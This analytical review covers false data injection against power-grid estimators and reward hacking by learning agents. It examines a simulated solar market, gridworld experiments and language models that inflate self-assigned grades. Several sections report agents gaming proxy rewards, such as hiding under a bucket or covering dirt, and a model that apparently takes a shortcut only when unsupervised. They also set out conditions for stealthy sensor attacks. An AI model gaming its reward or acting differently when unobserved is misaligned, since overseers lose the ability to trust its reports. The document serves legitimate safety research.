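More data would not help, as in the no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues, because flows of 60 and 40 MW with inaccurate meters produce the same readings as flows of 72 and 48 MW with accurate ones. Their proposal to compute the reward from beliefs about the true state also fails here if the belief is the operator's estimate, because that estimate already contains the error.

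A reading can therefore be false while satisfying every equation the operator checks, but the state it describes may still violate another physical limit. If the only power plant feeding line A can produce at most 65 MW, a reading of 72 MW is impossible however well it fits the other readings. Each kind of check can catch errors the other misses, although a consistent error that stays within every limit passes both.

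Unlike the person Xie and colleagues describe, a trading agent needs neither a model of the grid nor access to a meter. It receives prices and payments. If a lasting fault made the real-time price in the east higher than the day-ahead price there, an agent that happened to buy in the day-ahead market and sell in real time would earn money, and training would encourage it to make that trade more often. This is an inference from the theory, since neither Xie and colleagues nor Choi studied a learning trader.

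### Are the assumptions realistic?

Real grids do not obey the linear model exactly, and control centres normally use nonlinear equations. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that errors designed with the linear model might have little effect on large grids. Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010) tested this in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, using current control-centre software and a model of 14 substations, 27 buses and 40 branches. Very large false values went undetected in the cases they studied. In simulations by Jia and colleagues, the nonlinear estimator could weaken the effect on prices of false meter readings designed with the linear model, but false switch positions combined with false readings had a larger effect.

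The two findings are compatible because Teixeira and colleagues studied whether the alarm would go off, while Jia and colleagues studied how far prices would move. The proof also has a nonlinear version, in which Deng and colleagues show that the residual stays the same if the false readings differ from the true ones by exactly the difference between the predictions for two states. To match that difference, an attacker needs information about the grid's current operating state, which the linear version does not require.

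A second objection is that the adversary would need to know the grid's current layout, which changes often through maintenance and breakdowns. Liu and colleagues note that normally only the control centre has the current version. Choi cites work in which an adversary could estimate the layout from measurements, so secrecy may not be a complete defence. In *Data Injection Attacks in Electricity Markets*, Tajer (2017) objects that the earlier results on profit assume an all-knowing adversary, and instead analyses one with partial and imperfect information.

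Jia and colleagues compared attackers with different levels of knowledge. False data had a limited effect on prices when it did not depend on the grid's current state, and a larger effect when it did. In their strongest case, the false data can depend on every actual measurement. They call this generally unrealistic and use it only to bound the possible damage. The worst effect of false meter readings was also smaller in larger networks with the same proportion of spare measurements. The profit shown on a 14-bus network is therefore weak evidence of how much is at stake in a national grid.

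Attackers also have difficulty reaching many meters, which are inside guarded substations. Deng and colleagues report that an operator can rule out undetectable tampering by securing a basic set of meters, meaning a smallest set whose readings determine the grid's whole state, and that without other safeguards the secured meters must include such a set.

In the three-meter junction, for example, if the readings for A and B are certain to be right, the estimate can't shift by any c without contradicting one of them, so an error at C will be inconsistent with the other readings. In the 300-bus network, a basic set contains 299 of the 1,122 meters, or about 27%. Instruments that measure phase angles directly can reduce that number, but they rely on GPS timing signals, which can also be false. Guarding and encrypting a meter also doesn't correct a wrong calibration.

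Liu and colleagues also mention that people in the control room usually take part in decisions, and an experienced operator may notice that something looks odd. An agent that automatically acts on the estimate removes this safeguard unless its designers build in a substitute.

### Estimates that remember the past

The test described so far judges each set of readings separately. A dynamic estimator predicts the next state from the previous one, then corrects the prediction in proportion to the residual. Kurt, Ogundijo and colleagues (2018) use an estimator of this kind in *Online Cyber-Attack Detection in Smart Grid* and train a detector to look for anomalies that persist over time.

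Jin, Ye and Zhang (2025) prove in *Completely Stealthy and Energy-Stealthy Sensor Attacks With Constrained Channels* that no strictly stealthy attack on the sensors can make the state estimate insecure. Intuitively, new readings affect the estimate only through the residual, so false readings that never change the residual never change the estimate. This reasoning depends on the estimate having been right at some point, so it is less reassuring about meters that were wrong from the day they were installed.

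Weaker forms of stealth remain possible, in which false data affect the detector only slightly or for a limited time. Jin and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for two such forms when an adversary can reach only some of the sensor channels. The conditions depend on which channels those are and on how the system evolves. Generally, the less trace the false data leave, the stricter the conditions the system must meet. An operator can therefore use a model of the system to work out whether a few false sensors are enough for a stealthy attack.

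Strict stealth becomes possible again when there is no central estimator. *Secure Distributed Consensus Estimation under False Data Injection Attacks* (2025) analyses a system in which each sensor keeps its own estimate and exchanges data with its neighbours. False data in those exchanges can push a sensor's estimate arbitrarily far from the truth without affecting any residual-based detector. The paper also shows that the attack is harder when a sensor's own measurements, combined with those of any one neighbour, are enough to determine the full state, because the adversary then has to corrupt every channel into that sensor.

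Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, propose a test that compares each reading with a weighted average of recent readings. They prove that false alarms are rare when an adversary acts intermittently and that missed detections are rare when the false data exceed a minimum size, so neither guarantee covers a permanent error below that size.

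Other networks have the same weakness. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026) cites work on water networks in which false data that respected the conservation of water went unnoticed for long periods, although producing them required only local knowledge. Pedestrians, like electric power, do not appear or vanish at a junction, apart from those who use doors, stations and car parks. The researchers modelled walking flows in Melbourne from six years of counts to measure how much protection a conservation law provides. They calculated how far false counts could distort the estimated flows without raising an alarm, with and without a conservation check.

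The check reduced the worst distortion the researchers could find by 54% when one counter was false, but by only 19% when a third of the counters were false. Counters covered 1.18% of the walkable street segments, a far smaller share than a power grid's meters would cover, so these percentages do not apply to power grids. They are also upper estimates of the protection, because the researchers tried only one search method and a better one could find larger distortions.

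## A simulated solar market where agents back energy nobody generated

Xie and colleagues showed how a person could profit from false readings in an electricity market, but they did not train an agent. Ou, Xu and Zhang trained agents in *SolarChain-Eval* (July 2026), which simulates a solar market where a script falsifies some of the generation records. Agents trained without a penalty for invalid supply put more of it on the market than agents trained with one. The researchers conclude that the unpenalized agents exploit false data, but the increase could also come from agents that ignore whether data are false.

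### The market and its false records

The market has 50 simulated solar panels, ten each in Beijing, Shanghai, Chengdu, Shenzhen and Hangzhou, and uses real weather data. It covers 720 hours from April 2026. For each panel and hour, a program calculates the physical limit on output, then allows for losses and noise to produce a reported output. This gives 36,000 records. The program falsifies 1,800 of them (5%) and labels them as rejected.

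Ou and colleagues had used the same rate in a one-day test of the *SolarChain* prototype. Of the 60 false records, 28 showed generation at night, 26 were above the physical limit, and 6 were corrupted daylight readings. Accepting them all would have raised the day's recorded generation by 141.59 kilowatt-hours (kWh), or 6.98%.

*SolarChain-Eval* counts a record as invalid if it exceeds the physical limit or if the script falsified it, so even false records that look plausible are labeled correctly. If a panel produces 4 kWh but its record falsely reports 6, all 6 kWh count as invalid supply.

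The agent governs this market and does not trade in it. An episode lasts one day. Every hour the agent receives the state of the market, which the simulator builds from data on weather, generation and liquidity, and sets three numbers:

- the reward ratio α, the share of supply that goes to panel owners as a reward
- the liquidity ratio ℓ, the share that goes into a pool for buyers
- the burn rate b, which sets how many of the market's digital tokens it destroys and which also reduces demand

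The first two together can't exceed 0.98. The logged actions suggest that α can't go below 0.05 or ℓ below 0.20, so the agent always has to back some of the reported supply, by rewarding it or offering it for sale.

None of these numbers refers to a particular panel, so an agent in *SolarChain-Eval* can only back more or less of everything reported in a given hour. It can't learn to favour one panel, as the market agent with the faulty 6 kW meter could.

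### How a false record becomes traded energy

Suppose that in one hour the panels report G of verified generation and X of invalid supply. The pool still holds L from earlier hours, and buyers want D. The simulator then calculates:

- backed invalid supply, U = X(α + ℓ)/0.98
- artificial liquidity, ℓU
- energy available to buyers, L + ℓ(G + U)
- energy matched, which is the smaller of the energy available and D

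A burn rate of b multiplies demand by 1 − 0.8b, though never by less than 0.75.

In an example hour, there are 100 kWh of verified generation, 20 kWh of invalid supply and 60 kWh of demand, with an empty pool and no burning. A cautious agent sets ℓ to 0.40 and a generous one sets it to 0.89, and both set α to 0.09.

| | Cautious agent | Generous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Backed invalid supply (kWh) | 10 | 20 |
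| Energy available to buyers (kWh) | 44 | 106.8 |
| Artificial liquidity (kWh) | 4 | 17.8 |
| Energy matched (kWh) | 44 | 60 |
| Energy matched if no records were false (kWh) | 40 | 60 |

The cautious agent matches 4 kWh more than it could have with honest records. The generous agent creates over four times as much artificial liquidity but gains nothing from it in this hour, because the verified supply alone would have met the demand. The 46.8 kWh left over stays in the pool and could help later if supply runs short.

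False supply therefore increases the amount of energy matched only when buyers want more than the pool holds. An agent can create a lot of artificial liquidity without profiting from it.

### What the reward pays for

The reward gives credit for energy matched with demand, even if nobody generated it. In the example, the cautious agent gets the same credit for the last 4 kWh as for the first 40.

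A second part of the reward penalizes running the market badly. Its effect is visible in two of the simple rules used for comparison, a random rule that picks actions at random and a "myopic" rule that picks whatever looks best for the current hour. The two have almost the same violation rate and similar trading volumes and slippage (a measure of demand relative to the energy available), but the random rule scores 2.4 points less per day. This is probably because of a penalty for abrupt changes, since random actions change sharply from hour to hour.

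The third part, the physics penalty, subtracts points for backing invalid supply, based on an hourly violation rate between 0 and 1. The simulator calculates this rate using the labels that came with the data. Ou, Xu and Zhang trained one set of agents with the penalty and another without it, and recorded violations and artificial liquidity for both.

### Results with the penalty

The researchers trained agents with three standard algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) improves a policy in small steps. Soft actor-critic (SAC) encourages the agent to vary its actions. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural-network version of Q-learning, and here it chooses among 125 fixed combinations of the three actions. The third comparison rule, called static, is fixed and involves no learning.

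Each row below averages 90 simulated days, 30 for each of three random seeds. Trading volume and artificial liquidity are daily totals in megawatt-hours (MWh).

| Policy | Reward | Trading volume | Violation rate | Slippage | Artificial liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | −23.38 | 0.514 | 0.487 | 0.0140 | 0.1803 |
| Random | −25.46 | 0.480 | 0.477 | 0.0148 | 0.1137 |
| Myopic | −23.08 | 0.456 | 0.478 | 0.0144 | 0.1009 |
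| PPO | −22.35 | 0.470 | 0.452 | 0.0134 | 0.1453 |
| SAC | −22.26 | 0.521 | 0.446 | 0.0178 | 0.0686 |
| DQN | −23.23 | 0.491 | 0.469 | 0.0148 | 0.1298 |

SAC has the highest reward, the most trade and the least artificial liquidity, but also the highest slippage. PPO earns almost as much reward as SAC with twice the artificial liquidity. DQN does slightly worse than the myopic rule on reward and on artificial liquidity.

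On average, the learned policies score −22.61 and the simple rules −23.97. Ou, Xu and Zhang report a p-value below 10⁻²⁸ for this difference. Their calculation treats the simulated days as independent, but all the days for one seed test the same trained agent, and each algorithm has only three trained agents.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, shows why the number of seeds matters. With three seeds, its methods' uncertainty bands overlapped for most of training, leaving their order unclear. On two tasks, the first three runs agreed closely, but the next 17 gave different results. The ranking of PPO, SAC and DQN on the solar market is therefore provisional. The difference between training with and without the penalty is more reliable, because it went in the same direction for all three algorithms.

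The test days may also be training days, since thirty 24-hour episodes are enough to cover all 720 hours of data. Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 329 days of British data in *PowerMarketJax*, a set of simulated power markets, and kept 36 other days for evaluation. Without a similar split, an agent could do well by learning which hours of a single April had false records.

### Why the violation rate barely moves

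The violation rates in the table all lie between 0.446 and 0.487, even though SAC creates only 38% as much artificial liquidity as the static rule. The formula may explain this. The violation rate equals 1 in any hour when verified generation is zero, as it always is at night, and the agent backs any invalid supply. Because the agent apparently has to back at least a quarter of the reported supply, a single false night-time record sets the rate to 1 for that hour, whatever the agent does.

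This is an inference from the equation, not something the researchers report, but the numbers fit it. In the one-day data of Ou and colleagues, trading runs from 06:00 to 19:00, leaving ten hours without trading. With 28 false night-time records, most of those hours would contain at least one. Ten hours at a rate of 1 contribute 10/24, or 0.417, to the daily average, which is most of every policy's violation rate.

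If all ten dark hours count as 1, the average rate over the other 14 hours, which the agent can really influence, is about 5% for SAC and 12% for the static rule. In the daily average, this more than twofold difference appears as a gap of four percentage points.

It also means that most of the penalty is a fixed charge. The agent pays it every night and can't learn to avoid it.

### Results without the penalty

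When the researchers removed the penalty from training, the average artificial liquidity of the learned policies rose 76%, from 0.1146 to 0.2012 MWh per day. Average reward rose from −22.61 to 0.28.

| Policy | Artificial liquidity with penalty (MWh) | Without (MWh) | Average liquidity ratio with penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.1453 | 0.2238 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| SAC | 0.0686 | 0.1925 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
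| DQN | 0.1298 | 0.1874 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

The agents put a much larger share of reported supply into the pool, including supply from the false records. Their actions also became steadier, with the average change from one hour to the next falling from 0.105 to 0.028. Slippage fell for all three algorithms.

Ou, Xu and Zhang describe this as reward-maximising agents exploiting invalid generation. Most of the rise in reward that seems to support this description comes from a change in scoring, because the agents trained without the penalty were also scored without it. Trading volume is about 0.5 MWh per day in the main benchmark, and the entire reward without the penalty is 0.28, so trade in false energy can't account for a gain of 22.9 points.

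The violation rate can explain the gain from deleting the penalty. With the penalty, the learned policies had an average violation rate of 0.456. A penalty of two points for each hour at a rate of 1 would deduct 21.9 points from them over 24 hours. The weight of two is an estimate from the reported results, but at that weight, deleting the penalty would account for nearly all of the gain even if the policies never changed their behaviour. The static rule, which has a higher violation rate, would gain about 23 points from the deletion while backing exactly the same supply.

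### Exploitation or indifference?

An agent exploits false data if training favours its policy because the false data make that policy more rewarding. An indifferent agent would adopt the same policy if every record were accurate, and would back false supply only incidentally while backing real supply. Both would create more artificial liquidity than an agent penalised for creating it.

The static rule is a useful comparison because it can't exploit anything. It creates 0.1803 MWh of artificial liquidity per day. The agents trained without the penalty create an average of 0.2012 MWh, only 12% more, and their violation rates of 0.483 to 0.487 are almost identical to the static rule's 0.487. The agents trained with the penalty are the unusual ones by comparison, because they learned to hold back.

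The agents also show little sign of having benefited from false supply. In the simulator, slippage is demand divided by the energy available plus 0.05 MWh. If the daily trade of 0.5 MWh is spread evenly over 14 hours, demand is about 0.036 MWh per hour. In an hour when the pool held less than that, slippage would be at least 0.036/(0.036 + 0.05), or 0.42. One such hour would by itself raise the day's average to about 0.017. The reported averages in the main benchmark ranged from 0.013 to 0.018 and were lower without the penalty, so shortages were probably rare.

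Trading volumes support the same conclusion. If demand is the limit, volume should depend on how far the burn rate reduces demand, not on how much supply the agent backs. SAC had an average burn rate of 0.008 and traded 0.521 MWh. DQN had a burn rate of 0.081, for which the demand formula predicts 0.490 MWh, and it traded 0.491. For PPO, the formula predicts 0.481 MWh and the reported figure is 0.470. These are rough checks using averages, but they suggest that in most hours, as with the generous agent in the example, the false records added nothing to the energy matched.

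The agents may have raised their liquidity ratios because a fuller pool lowers slippage, which is a sensible aim even in a market with accurate records. If the reward penalizes slippage, false supply helps a little by making the pool look fuller, and this would be a small form of exploitation. But verified supply has the same effect, and in the one-day data, verified generation was about 14 times the energy that the false records would have added.

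The agents also do not make the false data. The script wrote it before training began, and no action changes a reading, so this is not wireheading. Whether it is reward hacking depends on what one compares. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a reward hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, but optimising it earns less true reward than that policy does. In one of the paper's examples, traffic control, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys as long as cars behave like typical human drivers.

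To apply this definition here, one could take the static rule as the base policy and the full reward, with its penalty, as the true reward. The full reward of the agents trained without the penalty is missing, but subtracting two points per hour of violation gives an estimate of about −23.0. This is slightly above the static rule's −23.4 and below the −22.6 of the agents trained with the penalty. On that estimate, optimising the reward without the penalty would not count as reward hacking. However, a weight of 2.05 instead of 2 would lower the estimate by about 0.6 points, enough to put it below the static rule, so the estimate cannot settle the question.

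A market that issues tokens for energy nobody generated has a problem whether its governing agent sought out the false records or was indifferent to them. But the distinction helps predict what would happen elsewhere. An indifferent agent backs false supply roughly in proportion to how much there is, while an exploiting agent would back more of it as it found better ways to do so.

### The penalty as a remedy

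Training with the penalty cut artificial liquidity by 43% compared with training without it. But the penalised agents still averaged 0.1146 MWh, slightly more than the random rule (0.1137) and the myopic rule (0.1009). Of these agents, only SAC did better than both rules.

One reason may be that the penalty targets the violation rate instead of artificial liquidity. Backed invalid supply depends on the sum of α and ℓ, while artificial liquidity also depends on ℓ separately. Suppose one agent sets α to 0.40 and ℓ to 0.20, and another sets them to 0.05 and 0.55. Both back 61% of the invalid supply, but the second creates 2.75 times as much artificial liquidity. PPO kept its reward ratio at the minimum almost all the time, so nearly everything it backed above the minimum went into the pool.

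More generally, an agent may gain more from violating a requirement than it loses to a fixed-weight penalty. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should not use fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. The weight does not specify an acceptable level of violation, so designers have to find a suitable weight by trial and error, and each attempt takes a full training run. In one of their examples, a neural network had to be at least half empty, and the search took seven runs. They also prove that for some problems no weight leads to the right solution. In one such problem, every weight below 1 breaks the limit, and every weight above 1 satisfies it by far more than necessary, which reduces performance.

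Engineers who use RL to control grid voltage face a similar trade-off. According to *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026), most existing methods rely on fixed penalties. Voltage violations persist if the penalty weight is too small, while the agent becomes overcautious and explores less if it is too large.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend stating the limit explicitly. In their example method, the weight rises during training while the agent violates the limit and falls once the agent is safely within it. This would not work in *SolarChain-Eval* with a limit of zero violations, because the agent can't avoid violations at night. The weight would keep rising without changing what happens then. The agent could meet a limit on daily artificial liquidity, or on violations in daylight.

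The market itself could also enforce the limit. Pan and colleagues define each agent's reward as its profit, without subtracting penalties for violating constraints. In their markets for wholesale power and grid services, the program that accepts bids has to stay within the network's limits, so an agent can't make up for a violation by earning more elsewhere. The solar market could do the same by excluding rejected records before the agent makes any decisions, as the original *SolarChain* prototype does with its verifier.

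The main weakness of the penalty experiment is that the penalty relies on labels that identify every false record, including any that stay below the physical limit. A market with such labels could delete the false records, leaving nothing to penalise. A real market would have only physics checks, meter inspections and similar evidence. A penalty based on those would miss some plausible false readings, and the agent would keep its full credit for backing them. The experiment therefore shows that agents respond to a penalty on invalid supply when every false record is labelled, but it does not test the more realistic case of an imperfect check.

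### A language model as auditor

Ou, Xu and Zhang also tested whether a language model, ChatGPT 5.5 mini, could supervise the trained agents. As Planner, it set limits on the three actions at the start of each day and decided what should trigger a review. As Auditor, it reviewed selected hours and either approved the agent's action or replaced it. They did not use the model during training.

In one logged case, the PPO agent trained without the penalty proposed a liquidity ratio of 0.931 and a burn rate of 0.2 for 3 p.m. The Auditor cut the liquidity ratio to 0.2 and the burn rate to zero, citing unsafe supply. By the simulator's equations, these changes reduced artificial liquidity in that hour by about 95%.

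The overall effect was much smaller. Among agents trained without the penalty, average artificial liquidity fell from 0.2012 MWh without the language model to 0.1901 MWh with it, or about 6%. Most of this drop came from PPO, where it fell by 0.0261 MWh, compared with 0.0054 for DQN and 0.0017 for SAC. Among agents trained with the penalty, the average rose slightly, from 0.1146 to 0.1181 MWh.

The Auditor changed most of the actions it reviewed, so it was not simply too lenient. For agents trained without the penalty, it reviewed 27–30% of hours and changed the action in more than 83% of those reviews. For agents trained with the penalty, it reviewed 34–37% of hours and changed the action in more than 95% of those reviews.

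The conditions for a review may be a better explanation. They included a gap between supply and demand, slippage, abrupt actions and invalid supply. The gap condition was met in 44% of hours and the invalid supply condition in only 10–12%, so many interventions may have had little to do with false records. With the penalty, the Planner and Auditor together even raised the average liquidity ratio of all three algorithms, for example from 0.40 to 0.48 for PPO. A higher ratio lets more false supply into the pool along with the real supply.

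The auditing layer did record each intervention and the reason for it, which could help a human investigator. Ou, Xu and Zhang conclude that the layer can't fully compensate for a badly specified reward, and their results support this. It is less clear how well a language model could limit invalid supply if that were its only task.

### Runs that could settle the question

The easiest test would be to score each set of agents by the reward used to train the other, which anyone could do because the researchers have released their data and code. Scoring the agents trained without the penalty by the full reward would show whether they do worse than the simple rules by the designer's own standard. Scoring the agents trained with the penalty by the reward that omits it would show how much market performance they gave up. Skalse and colleagues' test for hackable rewards needs the same two scores.

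The evaluation may already include some of the data needed to measure how much removing the penalty raises a score when behaviour stays the same. It has 1,620 episodes, or 18 sets of 90. Twelve sets cover the learned policies, with and without the penalty and with and without the language model. Three more cover the three simple rules in the main benchmark. The last three may well be the same rules scored without the penalty, which would allow a direct comparison.

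Rescoring can't show why an agent adopted its policy. The most informative way to find out would be to train agents without the penalty on a month of records that are all accurate. If their liquidity ratios also rose to about 0.8, the false records were not the cause. Lower ratios would mean that false supply had influenced what the agents learned.

A second experiment could move the false records to different hours while keeping the verified supply the same. An exploiting agent should raise its liquidity ratio in the hours with the most invalid supply, provided that the extra supply is worth something, while an indifferent agent's choices should not follow the false records. Because each action applies to all 50 panels at once, an agent could single out false data only through timing. A stronger test would give each panel its own liquidity ratio, so that an agent could learn to prefer the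 panels that report too much.

The value of false supply should vary as well. If demand were several times higher, the pool would often run short, and every false kilowatt-hour could earn credit, as it did for the cautious agent in the example. If artificial liquidity grew with scarcity, beyond what agents with accurate records would offer, that would be good evidence of exploitation.

Ou, Xu and Zhang plan to vary the reward weights and the frequency and severity of the false data, and to compare their agents with methods that enforce constraints during training. Those runs would show whether the 76% increase depends on one choice of settings. More seeds would also be useful. CRAX found that each seed beyond about five added little on most tasks, though its main results used ten.

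## Test worlds and simulators in which false readings pay

In *SolarChain-Eval*, a script wrote the false records and the agent could not change them. Other researchers have built small test worlds where the agent itself can produce the false reading. These worlds are simple enough that readers can usually work out what the agent did and how much reward it got for doing it.

### The tomato-watering world

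*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents nine small worlds for testing learning agents. In one, the agent waters tomato plants on a grid by stepping on them. At every step, each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out. When the agent stands on the square that holds a bucket, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered, although none has changed.

The agent learns from the observed reward, which is the number of plants that look watered at each step. The program also keeps count of the plants that really are watered. This count serves as the true reward, but the agent never receives it.

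Suppose four of ten plants are watered. Outside the bucket, the agent's observed reward and hidden score are both 4. When it enters the bucket, the observed reward rises to 10 while the hidden score stays at 4. If the agent remains there, the observed reward is 10 at every step while the plants dry out, and the hidden score falls to about 2 after 23 steps.

A single reading from inside the bucket doesn't reveal the error, because ten watered plants are a possible state. But the agent can water at most one plant per step, so six dry plants can't all recover at once. It is also very unlikely (about 0.2%) that ten plants would all stay watered for 20 steps with nobody tending them. A check that compared successive readings would therefore catch the error.

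Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to use the bucket instead of watering, which earned them a high observed reward but a poor hidden score. The averages exclude the worst quarter of the 20 runs because A2C's training was unstable.

Leike and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the test is unfair, and they accept that the algorithms are not at fault. An agent with only the observed reward to learn from can't tell whether the square holds a bucket or, say, the switch for a sprinkler that waters everything, because both would produce the same observations. The world is useful for testing methods that have some further source of information.

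*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* tests such a method on the tomatoes. An ordinary Q-learning agent again exploited the bucket. When the modified agent has a surprising experience, it predicts the policies it would have with and without learning from it, scores both by its current estimate of reward, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. Over ten runs, this agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

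However, the researchers gave it a lot of help. They first trained it in a version of the world without the bucket, and they gave it a model for scoring its predictions in which the bucket distorted nothing. A solar plant operator with an equally trustworthy model of the plant would already know a good deal about which meters to doubt.

### Language models in the same world

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models the 2017 worlds as grids of text characters. The models, which newer ones have since surpassed, had not been trained on the worlds. Each played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps in the tomato world.

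| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 | 9.85 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 | 7.08 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 | 4.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 | 0 |

The two scores differ only when the agent is in the bucket and some plants are dry. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had identical scores in all five batches of episodes, so it must have stayed out of the bucket almost entirely. It also kept the most plants watered. GPT-5-mini seems to have spent about 20 of its 50 steps in the bucket. That estimate relies on a maximum observed reward of about 55 over 100 steps, which Çağatan and Zhao infer from the 2017 results.

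The reason the models went there is much less clear. The prompt gave them the grid, their last few moves, their own symbol and the four directions they could move. It did not mention a goal or a reward, and the models never saw their scores. A model that walked onto an unfamiliar symbol out of confusion would get the same scores as one trying to look successful. Çağatan and Zhao left the goal out so that the models would not recognise the test and imitate safe behaviour.

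Çağatan and Zhao checked for confusion in a different world, Boat Race, a grid version of the CoastRunners game. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9.06 there. When the prompt told it to complete laps, its score rose to 21.96, still well below the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without being told. They conclude that an unclear task is not the main cause of the failures. But stating the goal removed more than half of the difference between the two models' scores, which suggests that confusion matters a great deal. The check also used the one model that had no gap on the tomatoes.

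A model can also score well because it is confused. In a world that tests whether agents accept being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the switch-off square for an object to collect. The tomato scores therefore show that three of the four models entered the bucket, but not that reward influenced them. Repeating the test with a prompt that asks for watered tomatoes would be an easy way to learn more.

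### What training did to the gap

Training models in these worlds is a better test, because reward then shapes their behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, in four of the worlds: Absent Supervisor, Boat Race, Island Navigation and Distributional Shift. They did not include tomato watering. Of these four, only Absent Supervisor and Boat Race have observed scores that differ from the hidden ones.

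In Absent Supervisor, an agent that takes a shortcut to the goal loses 30 points if a supervisor is present, as one is in half of the episodes. The hidden score deducts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is there. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model had an observed score of about −50 and a hidden score of about −56. After training, two of its three runs reached about 25 observed and 10 hidden, while the third stalled. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden, although its training had not fully converged.

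Both gaps are 15 points, the largest the rules allow, since the scores can differ by 30 points in half of the episodes. The totals also suggest that the models behaved differently. They would fit if the smaller model always took the shortcut and the larger one took it only when nobody was watching. If so, the larger model had learned when the penalty applied.

In Boat Race, an agent can collect reward by moving back and forth over one arrow instead of going around the track. During training, the 7-billion-parameter model's observed reward rose from about −24 to 22, while its hidden score rose from −23 to roughly zero. Training therefore created a gap between the two, but it did not lower the hidden scores, because the untrained models could barely play.

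Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to poor exploration, because the models found a rewarding trick early and never tried the safe route. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the failures, and assigning credit more finely to individual moves made no difference. Poor exploration can't fully explain the failures in Absent Supervisor, however, because the shortcut earns more observed reward whenever the supervisor is away. Training would still favor the shortcut in those episodes even if the model had tried the long route.

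### Rugs, cameras and reset buttons

Osei tried to stop the cleaning robot from covering dirt with a rug. The robot now lost two points each time it covered dirt, and two more if it ended an episode still carrying dirt. After retraining, it covered no dirt and delivered two of the four pieces to the bin. Its sensor score was 23, the same as before.

Osei proves that in this room the rise in the sensor score always equals deliveries plus penalised events. The penalty therefore measures exactly how far the sensor overstates the robot's work. In the final test the score rose by three, with two deliveries and one penalised event. Since the robot had covered nothing, it must have been holding a piece of dirt when time ran out, although Osei describes the policy as free of that behaviour.

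Here too, the penalty was combined with something else: demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, newer data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the original robot. The method also needs a program that detects every use of the rug, much as the penalty in *SolarChain-Eval* needed a label on every false record.

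An agent can also gain indirectly from a false reading. In Camera Dropbox, a small world in *MONA* (2025), an agent earns one point for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The episode ends when a camera detects a block going in. If the agent first pushes a block in front of the camera, the episode continues and the agent can earn more than one reward. Blocking the camera earns no points itself, but one extra point offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps.

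Metoyer's experiment with artificial needs (November 2026) gave the agent a more direct way to interfere. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number h between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows over time. Their combined strength, called the drive, is

D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²,

and the agent's extra reward at each step is the amount by which D falls. At the start, D is 0.75. Pressing the reset button sets all three needs to zero and earns 0.75 at once. If the needs then grow to 0.1 each, D rises to 0.03 and the agent loses 0.03, which is all that a second press can win back. This is why the extra reward can never total more than 0.75. Reaching the goal by a typical shortest route of 17 steps is worth another 0.98.

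The button nevertheless ruined training, as it did in a second game, where none of 20 runs solved the task with the button and all 20 did without it. In the key-and-door game, agents with the button usually reached the key (73–92% of episodes) but seldom opened the door (14–17%). Presses made up 6% to 27% of their actions, depending on the settings, compared with 14% for a random agent, so they were not pressing compulsively. When Metoyer replayed the trained policies, they collected 93–96% of the maximum reward available from the needs.

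Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that nearly random behaviour already relieves the needs so well that the learner can gain little by relieving them further. Frequent small rewards from the button may then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The logs fit this account, since only 7 of the 77 runs that reached the goal and later failed had ever begun to learn the task.

Penalizing each button press solved the problem when the penalty was large enough. Of 20 runs, 1 succeeded with no penalty, 3 with a penalty of 0.01 per press, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer had predicted only 3 successes at 0.1. With no extra reward, 11 of 20 runs succeeded, so a reward that the agent could reset without penalty was worse than none.

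This suggests that an agent in a power system may fail to learn its intended task even if the market caps payments at the physical limit. The evidence comes from one learning algorithm with largely fixed settings, and the button was always within the agent's reach.

### Is a self-assigned grade like a sensor?

Africa and Ting (November 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence summaries. The model graded itself in two conditions. In a control, it gave no grade and an outside score set its reward.

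When Llama's own grade set the reward for summaries, that reward rose to about 0.95, while measured quality was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control. Inflated grades don't always come with worse performance, since Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

ROUGE, the quality measure for summaries, counts words shared with a reference summary. A good summary that uses different words can score low, so some of the inflation in grades that did not affect reward may come from comparing two different scales. The difference between the conditions is more reliable because both use the same measure.

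In Africa and Ting's mathematical model, a self-grade is a "degenerate observation channel", meaning that the agent chooses what the instrument reports. A solar meter's reading, by contrast, normally depends on the panel's output, and an agent would have to do something to the meter or its surroundings to change it. A meter reading can also be physically impossible, such as 6 kW from a panel that can produce only 4 kW, but no physics check could reject a self-grade of 1 because that grade is allowed for any answer.

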